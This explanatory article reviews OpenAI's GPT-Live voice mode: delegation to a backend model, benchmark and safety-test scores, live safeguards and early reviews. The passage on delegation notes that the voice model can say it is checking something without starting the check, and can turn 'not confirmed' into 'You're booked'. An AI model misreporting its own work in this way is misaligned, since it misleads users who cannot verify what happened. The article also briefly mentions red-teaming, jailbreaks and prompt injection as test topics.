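Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* reports that users can also ask GPT-Live to speak more slowly during a conversation. There is no precise speed control, so the result depends on how the model interprets the request. "Slow down" might mean pronouncing the words more slowly or explaining fewer steps at a time. If the model chooses the wrong meaning, a user trying to follow a recipe hears drawn-out words but still gets too many instructions at once.

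If the model slows its speech by adding long silences between words, the user may think it has finished and start to speak. OpenAI's sample instructions for slow speech instead ask the model to lengthen its syllables and keep the pauses between sentences short.

### Translating while someone is still speaking

In live translation, unlike in ordinary conversation, the model is supposed to talk while the user talks. The difficulty is choosing how far behind to stay. A German sentence that begins "Ich habe den Brief gestern" ("I ... the letter yesterday") may end with "geschrieben" (written) or "verbrannt" (burned). A translator who starts too soon has to guess the verb and perhaps correct it, but waiting for every sentence to end leads to long silences followed by a rush of words.

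The model must also translate everything it hears instead of responding to it. If a tourist asks "Where is the station?", GPT-Live should translate the question, even if it could answer it. In its sample instructions for an interpreter, OpenAI tells the model not to answer questions or obey commands in the user's speech, to translate each phrase only once, and to continue from the next untranslated word after a pause. OpenAI probably included these rules because the model had sometimes answered the speaker or repeated itself, although the guide doesn't report how often.

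A turn-based model avoids some of these errors because it receives a whole passage, including the final verb, before it translates.

### OpenAI's preference test

For the launch, OpenAI asked people to compare matched five-to-ten-minute conversations with GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode. It asked about overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. Raters preferred GPT-Live-1 in 75.7% of the comparisons and GPT-Live-1 mini in 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*.

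Indriawan (2026), in *GPT-Live review*, published by the software vendor eesel AI, also gives OpenAI's average ratings out of seven:

| Model | Preferred to Advanced Voice Mode | Flow | Pleasantness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Live-1 | 75.7% | 4.96 | 5.19 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 69.2% | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Advanced Voice Mode | – | 3.80 | 3.82 |

The two new versions differ more in their ratings than in their preference percentages. The mini version beat Advanced Voice Mode by 0.53 points for flow, less than half of GPT-Live-1's lead of 1.16. The gap can be smaller in the percentages because they count how often people chose a model, however small its advantage. Even GPT-Live-1 scored only about 5 out of 7.

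OpenAI didn't disclose how many comparisons it made, who the raters were, or whether they knew which model they were talking to. Neither the launch announcement nor OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) explains what "matched" meant in practice. If there were 100 independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error for GPT-Live-1 would be:

1.96 × √(0.757 × 0.243 / 100) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points

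Its lead over Advanced Voice Mode would still be clear, but the 6.5-point gap between the two new versions could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error would shrink to 2.7 points and that gap would probably be real. But more raters wouldn't help if OpenAI had chosen people unusually keen on the new model.

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. Advanced Voice Mode was easy to beat by then, and raters might have shown a much weaker preference for GPT-Live if the alternative had been Gemini Live.

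### Why preference doesn't measure timing errors

Besides timing, GPT-Live differed from Advanced Voice Mode in its remastered voices and its ability to get answers from GPT-5.5. A rater might overlook several interruptions if the answer was better. Asking separate questions about turn-taking and interruptions may have reduced this problem, but people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate every part of it higher.

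A preference also doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. Suppose a rater pauses to think 20 times in each conversation, and Advanced Voice Mode interrupts eight of those pauses. The rater might prefer GPT-Live whether it interrupts seven pauses or none, and either result would count as one vote for GPT-Live.

Live conversations also test the two models under different conditions. After the first reply, the rater says different things to each model, and may speak more carefully to one that has already interrupted. A rater who talks without hesitating hardly tests how a model handles pauses.

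Researchers measure timing errors directly by playing the same recordings to each model and tallying its responses, as Agora did on a small scale. OpenAI published tests of this kind when it released GPT-Live-1 to developers in September. They covered pauses, interruptions, backchannels, speech addressed to someone else, and the delay before a reply.

OpenAI also reported early evaluations by Speak, which makes a language-learning app. Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems did. This result measures timing errors more directly than the preference test does, but it doesn't show how many interruptions remained. It also doesn't show whether learners had to wait longer for the tutor after they finished speaking, which would be the easiest way to achieve such a reduction.

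## How GPT-Live hands search and hard questions to a stronger model

GPT-Live's voice model has to keep pace with the conversation, so it can't stop for half a minute to search the web or work through a chemistry problem. It passes such tasks to a backend model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps talking while that model works. OpenAI calls this delegation. Thinking Machines Lab and Sakana AI had already separated talking from reasoning in similar ways.

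### What happens during a hand-over

When a voice session begins, before the user has asked anything, OpenAI's server opens a second session with the backend model and has it process the conversation's initial context, according to Uberti and Malkani. In an existing chat, that context presumably includes the earlier messages. The server also sets up tools the backend model may need, such as web search, and keeps the backend session available until the call ends.

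The voice model has to recognize when a request needs the stronger backend model. In the API version, it calls that model by generating a special marker, separate from anything it says aloud. OpenAI advises developers to list what the backend model can do and which requests should trigger the marker, such as a request to change a booking. Greetings and requests to repeat something the backend model has just found shouldn't trigger it.

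The server sends the task to the backend model asynchronously, so the voice model carries on without waiting for the reply. It might say "let me check", answer another question or stay quiet, and the user can add details in the meantime. When the result arrives, the voice model rephrases it and works it into the conversation.

In October, OpenAI gave GPT-Live a wider range of short phrases for announcing a search, according to its ChatGPT release notes. Users had presumably been hearing the same few phrases repeatedly.

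### Keeping the wait short

"Let me check" fills a second or two. Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model can't hide an arbitrarily slow response, so they tried to shorten every part of the wait:

wait = routing + reading the context + reasoning + tool calls

They give no figures for these parts, but an invented example shows why it helps to open the backend session early. Suppose the conversation has 20,000 tokens of context and the backend model reads 10,000 tokens per second. If it started reading only when the request arrived, the user would wait two seconds before it began reasoning. If it had already processed all but the last 300 tokens, reading the rest would take 0.03 seconds.

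Later requests also benefit because the server keeps sending them to the same session and reuses the text the backend model has already processed. If the machine running that session fails, OpenAI can recover easily.

Reasoning and tool calls probably take longer than reading. Suppose the model makes three one-second searches in a row and needs 0.7 seconds after each to read the results and decide what to do next. That adds 5.1 seconds, and avoiding one search saves 1.7 seconds. OpenAI therefore adjusted the reasoning effort, the output length, the tool descriptions and the number of exchanges between the model and its tools. Less reasoning and fewer searches can also make an answer worse, and Uberti and Malkani don't report how much quality, if any, OpenAI gave up for speed.

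Outside developers can start even earlier. Their software receives transcript fragments while the user is still talking, and OpenAI suggests using them for speculative lookups. For example, a restaurant's system could search for free tables as soon as the caller has mentioned Friday and four people, while the caller is still asking for a window seat. If the caller then switches to Saturday, the software has to discard the first result.

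### One request from start to finish

In this invented example, a user asks about a train and then changes the day. The delays are also invented, except for the 1.1 seconds GPT-Live takes to start each ordinary reply, which comes from Agora's measurements.

| Time | Conversation | Backend model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The call begins | The server opens a session and loads the context |
| 10.0–13.0 s | The user asks "When's the last train from Leeds to York on Friday?" | Idle |
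| 13.2 s | The voice model delegates the question | Starts to search for Friday |
| 14.1–15.3 s | GPT-Live says "Let me look that up" | Searching |
| 16.0–17.5 s | The user says "Sorry, I meant Saturday" | Searching |
| 17.7 s | The voice model delegates the correction | Starts to search for Saturday |
| 18.6–19.8 s | GPT-Live says "Saturday, got it" | Returns the Friday result, which the software discards |
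| 20.0–22.0 s | The user asks "Is York cold in March?" | Searching |
| 23.1–24.6 s | GPT-Live says "It can be, so take a coat" | Returns the Saturday result at 24.0 s |
| 24.8 s | GPT-Live starts to give the time of the Saturday train | Idle |

After correcting the day, the user waits 7.3 seconds for the answer, but someone is talking for 4.7 of those seconds. The remaining 2.6 seconds of silence are split into four short pauses, whereas a system that went quiet during the search would leave one long gap.

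If the software passed on the Friday result when it came back, GPT-Live might give the time of the Friday train as the answer to the question about Saturday. OpenAI's developer guide, *Migrate to GPT-Live*, recommends giving a task a new version number whenever the user changes it, so that the software can recognise an outdated result. OpenAI hasn't explained how ChatGPT itself handles this.

### The messages in the API

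When OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to outside developers in September, it offered two ways to run the backend. In Responses delegation, OpenAI runs one of its own text models and passes context and results back and forth. In client delegation, the developer's software does this work, and the backend can be any model or program, including another company's.

Client delegation makes the hand-over visible. For the correction in the train example, the developer's software would receive a message like this, with a few fields left out:

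```
{
  "type": "session.delegation.created",
  "offset_ms": 17700,
  "delegation": { "id": "item_42", "target": "client" }
}
```

It contains an identifier and a time in milliseconds, but no question. The software has to work out from the transcript and its own records what the user wants. Once it has an answer, it sends a commentary message with the same identifier:

```
{
  "type": "session.commentary.append",
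  "event_id": "result_7",
  "delegation_id": "item_42",
  "content": "Last direct train on Saturday: 23:14 from Leeds."
}
```

Developers can send a "commentary" message to have the voice model say something aloud in its own words. A "thinking" message gives the model facts to use but not announce, for example that the search is still running. An "instructions" message changes the model's behaviour. Each message can hold up to 500 tokens.

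GPT-Live doesn't speak thinking messages aloud, but OpenAI warns that their content can influence what it says later. If a developer puts a customer's password in one, GPT-Live might read it out.

The system can also request a spoken acknowledgement automatically after each delegation. According to OpenAI's API reference, developers can set how long it waits before doing so, although the model may still speak earlier. One of OpenAI's examples uses a wait of 800 milliseconds. With that setting, a lookup that takes half a second can go straight to the answer, because a commentary message cancels the pending acknowledgement.

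Delegation also lets the API version handle images, which its voice model can't accept. The developer sends a photo to a backend model that can interpret it, and the backend returns the relevant findings as text.

### The backend models at launch

In ChatGPT, the user's plan and chosen level determined which version of GPT-5.5 did the work, according to OpenAI:

| Setting | Voice model | Backend model |
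| --- | --- | --- |
| Mini version | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Instant | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Medium | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-5.5 Thinking, medium effort |
| High | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-5.5 Thinking, high effort |

So a difficult physics question went to the fast model if the user had chosen Instant, however readily the voice model delegated it.

### Scores on science, search and telephone support

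OpenAI tested the system on GPQA, a set of expert-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information on the web. A third test, τ³-Voice Telecom, simulates calls to a telephone company's support line. The Decoder reported these results, and the telecom figures are approximate:

| System | GPQA | BrowseComp | τ³-Voice Telecom | Time per telecom task |
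| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Live-1 High | 84.2% | 75.2% | 65% | 385 s |
| GPT-Live-1 Instant | – | – | 37% | 225 s |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | – | 31.6% | – | – |
| Advanced Voice Mode | 45.3% | 0.7% | 30% | 385 s |

GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Advanced Voice Mode did clearly better than that, but not by much. Its BrowseComp score is more striking because it could search the web too. BrowseComp questions usually take a long chain of searches, each building on the last, and the older model probably couldn't keep that up.

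In τ³-Voice Telecom, an AI model plays a customer with a problem, which the voice agent has to understand and solve over several turns. The score is the share of tasks the agent completes. This test is closer to everyday use than GPQA, because one mistake in listening, delegating or reporting can make the whole call fail.

OpenAI used an internal version of the test in which its latest reasoning models simulated the customer, so the scores are hard to compare with anyone else's. A simulated customer may also be more patient and articulate than a real person whose phone has stopped working.

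At High, GPT-Live-1 took as long per task as Advanced Voice Mode but solved more than twice as many. Instant was much quicker but failed more often. Dividing the time per task by the share of tasks solved gives the conversation time per solved problem:

High: 385 / 0.65 ≈ 592 seconds

Instant: 225 / 0.37 ≈ 608 seconds

Advanced Voice Mode: 385 / 0.30 ≈ 1,283 seconds

By this measure the two GPT-Live levels are equally efficient, at about ten minutes per solved problem. Most callers would still prefer High, since they usually have to call again when a quick call doesn't solve their problem.

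### How much of the gain comes from the backend

OpenAI published comparisons of GPT-Live only with Advanced Voice Mode. The clearest way to measure how much worse the answers get when they go through speech would be to give GPT-5.5 the same questions in writing.

Most of the gain over Advanced Voice Mode on the telecom test appears to come from the stronger backend. High scored 35 points above Advanced Voice Mode, while Instant scored only 7 points above it. Instant and High use the same voice model, so the 28 points between them must come from the change from GPT-5.5 Instant to the reasoning version. That is roughly 80% of the gain. The new voice model may account for even less than the remaining 20%, since Instant could also draw on a newer text model. The figures are approximate, but even with errors of two or three points, the backend would still account for most of the gain.

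Almost all the gain on BrowseComp must come from the backend, because the backend does the searching. The mini version could use only the fast GPT-5.5 Instant, yet it scored 31.6%, which is far above 0.7% but less than half the score at High.

The GPQA score also gives an idea of how reliably the voice model delegates. Suppose it does no better than Advanced Voice Mode on the questions it keeps, and that GPT-5.5 answers every question it receives correctly. If *d* is the share of questions it delegates, then:

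d × 100% + (1 − d) × 45.3% = 84.2%

This gives a *d* of about 71%. GPT-5.5 surely made some mistakes, so the real share was probably higher. If it was right 90% of the time, the voice model must have delegated about 87% of the questions. On BrowseComp, the same calculation gives a minimum of 75%.

So the voice model usually recognises when it needs help with a very hard question. These tests provide little evidence about ordinary questions, where the need for help is less obvious.

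### When the voice model doesn't ask for help

A question about today's weather clearly requires a search, but a question about who runs a company may not seem to, because the voice model may have learned a name in training. If that person has since left, the user gets a fluent but outdated answer and can't tell from the voice that GPT-Live didn't look it up. Delegating everything would avoid this but would waste computing power and slow down small talk.

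GPT-Live can also say it is checking something without starting the check. The spoken words and the marker that starts the backend are separate outputs, so the model can produce the words without the marker. The user then waits for a result that won't come. OpenAI warns developers that a phrase like "I'm checking that" doesn't confirm that any work has started. Software can detect the problem because no delegation message arrives, but a person listening to the call can't.

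The wording of a developer's instructions may affect how reliably the model delegates. In its prompting guide, OpenAI tells developers to name the marker and not to write "delegate to the backend", but the sample prompt in *Migrate to GPT-Live* uses that phrase. Both wordings may work, but developers would be wise to test them.

### Talking before the answer arrives

While GPT-Live waits for the stronger model, it could often fill the time with a plausible guess at the answer. OpenAI's template for developers includes an instruction not to guess. Without that rule, GPT-Live might say that a museum closes at six and then, four seconds later, that it closes at five. A user who had already hung up would not hear the correction.

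Empty talk does less harm, but it gets tiresome during a long search. OpenAI advises developers to send updates only when something useful has changed, such as when a step is complete or the user needs to answer a question. A travel assistant can usefully say that it has found flights and is now comparing prices, but silence would be more pleasant than hearing "still looking" every few seconds.

### What can get lost between the two models

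The backend model may never receive the conversation's audio. OpenAI says that in the API version, delegation doesn't automatically send it audio, so it usually works from text. Relying on text brings back some of the weaknesses of the 2023 voice system. If the transcript contains "fifty" where the user said "fifteen", the backend model may search for the wrong thing. It also can't hear that the user sounded doubtful.

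OpenAI suggests letting users type order numbers and similar details, then sending the exact text to the backend. For decisions that depend on the sound itself, such as recognising the beep of an answering machine, it suggests running a separate detector on a copy of the audio, which adds cost.

The voice model can also lose information when it paraphrases the result. "The booking request went through, but the hotel hasn't confirmed it" might become "You're booked." OpenAI tells developers to have the backend report an action as complete only after the tool confirms it, and say plainly when the outcome is unclear. If a disclosure requires exact words, developers can play a recording instead.

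Even a correct result may not reach the user. For example, the backend can finish a booking just as the user interrupts the sentence announcing it, and the user may then ask for the same booking again. OpenAI therefore advises developers to check both the booking record and the audio the user heard, and to find out whether an action has already happened before retrying it.

ChatGPT users have to use the screen to approve certain actions, because OpenAI doesn't support spoken approval. This is inconvenient for someone who is cooking, but it means ChatGPT can't send an email after mishearing something as "yes".

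A page of text from a reasoning model would take several minutes to read aloud, so the voice model has to leave most of it out. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes, that it was still improving the depth and detail of GPT-Live's answers. Any lack of detail could come from the voice model's summaries, a backend tuned for speed, or both.

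OpenAI's guides describe these failures but not how often they occur. GPT-Live-1 High failed about 35% of the tasks in the telecom test, but that figure combines failures caused by bad hand-overs, mishearing, and mistakes by GPT-5.5. To separate these causes, testers would have to record for each failed task whether the voice model delegated it, whether the backend's answer was right, and what the customer heard.

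### Replacing the backend, and what ChatGPT Voice uses now

The design's main advantage, as with Sakana's KAME, is that OpenAI can improve the answers without training a new voice model. In GPT-Live's API, developers using Responses delegation can change the backend model during a call, but they must start a new session to change the voice model.

OpenAI had a reason to use this advantage one day after GPT-Live launched, when it began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). But Voice didn't get access to GPT-5.6 until 9 September, so for two months people who typed could use a newer model than people who talked. Voice got GPT-6 Astra the same day, only six days after OpenAI introduced that model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September.

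The voice model was still GPT-Live-1 at that point, and its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, didn't come out until October. OpenAI had apparently changed the backend without a new voice model, as it had promised. The two-month delay was long for a part that is supposed to be easy to replace, but it was much shorter than the about two years that Advanced Voice Mode had stayed with the GPT-4o generation.

The September update also removed the separate Instant, Medium and High levels for Voice. Users now choose the backend model and its reasoning effort with the same controls they use in text chat, and the options depend on their plan.

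Those controls have since changed. On 7 October, OpenAI began moving text chat to GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and to the smaller GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users. GPT-6 Astra powers only the Pro setting, according to OpenAI's guide to the model menu. The October announcement doesn't mention Voice, and the mid-November help page for ChatGPT Voice lists the voice models but not the backend models. The last backend models OpenAI named for Voice are GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Voice shares its controls with text chat, so when users ask a hard question aloud, most paying users probably now get GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go users probably get GPT-6 Luna.

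## Safety tests and safeguards published with the launch

On launch day, OpenAI published a system card with the results of its safety tests for GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini. Both versions could delegate to a backend model during the tests, as they do in ChatGPT, so the scores measure the combined performance of the voice model and its backend. OpenAI compared each version with its predecessor in Advanced Voice Mode, which also had a standard and a mini model.

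### Real recordings and generated prompts

OpenAI took one set of test prompts from recordings of real conversations that people had agreed to share. It first took steps to reduce the personal information in the recordings. For each category, it built the test around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal replies.

People who share their recordings may not be typical users. For example, someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts is probably less likely to share recordings than someone who practises Spanish with it. OpenAI therefore also generated prompts from its safety policies, aimed at rare situations and borderline cases, and converted them into speech. This second set adds two categories, hate and gore.

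The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. OpenAI says only that it evaluated each response for safety. For its text models, OpenAI uses AI graders that check whether a reply contains anything its policies disallow. If it scored GPT-Live the same way, a score of 0.97 means 97% of the replies passed.

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* mistakenly describes the same numbers as the share of queries that the models "flagged". If a user says they haven't slept for four days and have been chosen to save the world, a model can pass without flagging anything, by answering calmly and suggesting a doctor. It would fail if it recognised the warning signs but encouraged the belief.

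### Did anyone judge the tone of voice?

OpenAI writes that it transcribed the real recordings, generated the model's response and evaluated that response. This leaves unclear whether GPT-Live heard the original recordings or received only the transcripts. GPT-Live did hear the generated prompts as audio. OpenAI does not mention a grader who listened to the replies for either set.

A grader with only a transcript might not be able to tell whether GPT-Live said "That sounds really hard" kindly or mockingly. The grader might also miss a suggestive tone in an otherwise innocent sentence, or an interruption at a bad moment. Willison found that GPT-Live laughed at remarks he hadn't meant as jokes, and a grader might miss it if the model laughed while someone described a panic attack.

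### Results on real recordings

| Category | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 mini | Advanced Voice Mode mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

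Results improved most on illicit behaviour, where the share of failed replies fell from 26% to 3% for the standard model and from 40% to 6% for the mini. They also improved clearly on self-harm. Of the 12 comparisons, six show a gain, four show no change and two show a loss.

The comparison somewhat favours GPT-Live, because OpenAI built the test around Advanced Voice Mode's weaknesses. If two equally safe models each failed on 5 of 100 prompts, with no failures in common, the first would score 0 and the second would score 1 on a test made up of the first model's failures. OpenAI's selection can't have been that extreme, since Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.96 for sexual content, but it may explain part of the improvement. GPT-Live-1's 3% failure rate on difficult requests for illicit help is still low, regardless of how Advanced Voice Mode compares.

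GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, down from 0.88 for the older model. The same bias makes this fall more worrying, because the prompts were chosen partly for having been handled badly by the older model. OpenAI says that neither this fall nor the mini version's fall from 0.97 to 0.95 for sexual content is statistically significant.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but its statement allows a rough estimate. If it used the usual 5% threshold and treated the two models' replies as independent, a fall of 0.06 becomes significant when:

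0.06 > 1.96 × √((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / n)

The decline would be statistically significant with more than about 270 prompts, so the category probably had fewer than that. With 200 prompts, the results would be compatible with a change anywhere between a fall of 13 percentage points and a rise of one. The decline could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a substantial real decline.

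Both new models also scored lowest on emotional reliance, where about 18% of GPT-Live-1's replies and 22% of the mini version's failed.

### Results on generated prompts

| Category | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 mini | Advanced Voice Mode mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
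| Gore | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Personal data | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Mental health | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

Here GPT-Live improved in all 16 comparisons, often by a lot. Mental health was the weakest category, where GPT-Live-1 failed in about one reply in six and the mini version in about one in five.

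Results on emotional reliance improved strongly on these prompts but not on the real recordings. OpenAI's general explanation for such differences is that the generated prompts contain clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often more ambiguous, have a longer history, and include users who keep pushing the model towards an unsafe reply. It adds that failures in real conversations can be subtler and less severe.

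The real recordings are probably a better guide to emotional reliance than prompts written to test a policy. Dependence tends to develop gradually, as when someone talks to the chatbot every evening and stops calling friends, and such prompts can hardly reproduce that. OpenAI said at launch that it was starting longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance among users.

### Why the scores aren't failure rates

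Neither test shows how often GPT-Live gives unsafe replies in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and didn't weight them by how common they are. An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, that 5% of those are as difficult as the test, and that GPT-Live-1 fails in 4% of the difficult ones:

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.000002

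That is two conversations in a million, far below the 4% in the test. But it would still mean 200 unsafe replies in 100 million conversations, plus any failures in easier conversations.

A company can estimate the real rate by measuring live traffic. OpenAI reported early measurements of this kind for its text model GPT-5.1, covering mental health, emotional reliance, and self-harm and suicide. It contrasted them with offline tests, which are closer to a "worst case". OpenAI says in the GPT-Live card that its monitoring can measure how common such problems are, but it gives no figures.

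### Checking speech that the user has already heard

During a call, separate safeguards check what the user and the model say. If they detect something potentially unsafe, they can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, show support resources as text or play a spoken safety message, which helps users who aren't looking at the screen. In higher-risk cases, they can end the call.

Live speech is harder to check than writing. A company can hold back a written answer until a check is complete, but this is difficult with live speech because OpenAI has to deliver every audio frame on time. OpenAI also can't retract a sentence once the user has heard it.

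Full duplex may make this worse. A turn-based model can generate its reply faster than the phone plays it, so software can check the end of the reply while the user is still hearing the beginning. A model that works like Moshi needs the user's latest sound before it can produce the next frame of audio, so it can't generate speech in advance. OpenAI hasn't said how far ahead GPT-Live generates speech, if at all.

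Suppose GPT-Live speaks 2.5 words per second, and a check takes 0.8 seconds to recognise a problem and stop the sound. The user would hear two more words in that time. That is enough to convey a dangerous drug dose or an insult, but it would reveal little of a long explanation of how to make a weapon.

OpenAI could delay all speech by 0.8 seconds to give the check time to run. On the phone Agora tested, ordinary replies would then start after about 1.9 seconds instead of 1.1, and every "mhmm" would come late.

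An early check also has to judge unfinished sentences. "The quickest way to kill them is" could be the start of advice about weeds. The earlier conversation usually makes the meaning clear, but a strict check will sometimes stop a harmless answer, and a lenient one will let more harmful speech through. Ending a call by mistake could be especially bad for someone in distress, who may feel abandoned. OpenAI hasn't published how often the checks intervene, how quickly they act, or how often they are wrong.

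### Crisis support and teenagers

For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing support to voice, including crisis helplines vetted by experts. In text chats, OpenAI had begun to move sensitive conversations to safer models and to suggest breaks during long sessions, but the launch documents for GPT-Live don't mention either measure.

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to behave in an age-appropriate way with teenagers and added other protections that it doesn't describe in detail. Parents can use ChatGPT's parental controls to decide whether their teenager may use Voice. If a conversation shows signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent, OpenAI may notify parents whose accounts are linked to the teenager's. Parents don't get this alert if they haven't linked their account or if the teenager is using an adult's account.

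The July card has no separate scores for teenagers, so it's hard to tell how well the training worked. OpenAI does test some text models for this, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a section on replies to users under 18. Those tests can't show how GPT-Live responds to a child's voice.

An outside assessment from before GPT-Live suggests where problems are most likely. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT and several rivals. Its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025), rated the risk of teenagers using chatbots for this purpose as "unacceptable". It found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions. GPT-Live's scores on generated prompts, 0.98 for self-harm and 0.84 for mental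 health, follow a similar pattern, although they come from a different kind of test and aren't specific to teenagers.

### What the red-teamers tried

OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company attack the models in several languages, a practice called red-teaming. They did this without the safeguards that normally monitor a call, to test the models' own training. The first round came before the models had any safety training, and two more followed as OpenAI improved the models.

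The testers covered self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation. They also looked at risks specific to sound, such as childlike voices, altered audio, and attempts to make the model identify a speaker or infer sensitive traits from a voice. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o for speaker identification and unauthorised voice generation in 2024.

The early rounds led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The models already followed its policies on some other risks, including imitating real voices. OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust. It doesn't report how many people took part, how many attacks they tried or how many succeeded. "Robust" seems too strong for emotional reliance, since almost a fifth of GPT-Live-1's replies failed on the difficult recordings.

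### Why OpenAI didn't rate the voice models "High"

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to judge whether a model could contribute to severe harm. The framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). A "High" rating in any of these areas calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither voice model could plausibly reach "High" in any area when working without delegation.

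OpenAI's explanation differs by area:

- For biology and chemistry, it relies on the backend model's safeguards. Automated monitors can also end a potentially harmful call or make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it, and OpenAI can act against individual users.
- For cybersecurity, it again points to the backend's safeguards. It adds that the voice models can't run code and, at launch, had no broad access to tools of their own.
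- For AI self-improvement, it ran no tests, because both voice models had done worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking in several evaluations of intelligence.

The conclusion is plausible, since OpenAI built the voice models for conversation and left difficult work to another model, but OpenAI gives little support for it. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI explains how it limits misuse, not how much the voice models know. The argument about self-improvement works only if GPT-5.5 Thinking is below "High" in that area, which OpenAI doesn't say in the GPT-Live card.

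A user who asks GPT-Live about a dangerous virus may get an answer from a much more capable backend, so the decision also doesn't mean the product people use is below "High". OpenAI promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools.

### What changes with a new backend

When GPT-Live delegates a task, the backend model's safety training affects the result. OpenAI says it released GPT-5.5, the backend at launch, with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". OpenAI tested the fast version, GPT-5.5 Instant, separately. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Another test uses simulated users in difficult conversations about mental health.

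These protections don't cover what the voice model says on its own. A conversation about a lonely weekend probably doesn't trigger a search or a long chain of reasoning, so the voice model may handle all of it. In that case, a safer backend would do little to improve GPT-Live's weak score for emotional reliance.

The voice model can also make a safe answer unsafe by shortening it, for example by leaving out a warning that two medicines are dangerous together for people with kidney disease. Testing the backend alone would not reveal this.

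OpenAI added GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to Voice in September, so the July scores no longer cover every combination of voice model and backend that people use. The new backends may well be safer, and OpenAI publishes separate tests for models such as GPT-6 Astra. But to know how safe each combination is, OpenAI would have to repeat the voice tests with each new backend, including cases where the voice model shortens an answer or doesn't delegate.

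If a developer uses another company's model as the backend, the safety of delegated answers depends on that company's safety training or on any checks the developer adds.

OpenAI has since replaced the voice model too. GPT-Live-1.1 has powered Voice for Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). The new model recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the July figures should not be taken as scores for the newer model.

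## What reviewers and users reported in the first weeks

Many articles about GPT-Live in July 2026 repeated OpenAI's announcement or described its press briefing. A few writers tried the model themselves. Their accounts show what bothered or pleased them, but not how often anything happened, because unlike Agora, they didn't count errors.

### Who had used the model

Willison had preview access in the iPhone app for a few weeks before the launch. His longest conversation, while he walked his dog and photographed pelicans, lasted an hour, compared with five to ten minutes in OpenAI's preference test. But OpenAI was still changing the version he used, and he could report faults before the public saw them.

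Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations* appeared on 9 August, a month after the launch. Its author usually prefers typing and had paid little attention to the new voice mode before having "a few long-drawn conversations" with it. The article is mainly a guide, so it is more about what GPT-Live can do than about any faults.

ZDNET also tested the model, and its main findings were favourable, according to a short second-hand summary in AInauten's *I tested ChatGPT's Live Voice upgrade, and it almost felt human*.

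Other articles look like reviews but rely on what OpenAI said or demonstrated. The Verge's *ChatGPT’s upgraded voice mode is better at shutting up* reports claims from a press briefing, though its headline reads like a verdict. The Deep View's *Why the latest ChatGPT Voice feels more human* is by someone who knew the old mode well, but it describes OpenAI's demonstration of the new one. TechRadar's *Got ChatGPT’s new voice mode?*, published the day after the launch, explains how to check whether an account has the new model (a "Live" label appears at the top of voice chats) and mentions that OpenAI had acknowledged early bugs.

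### Fewer interruptions, more small noises

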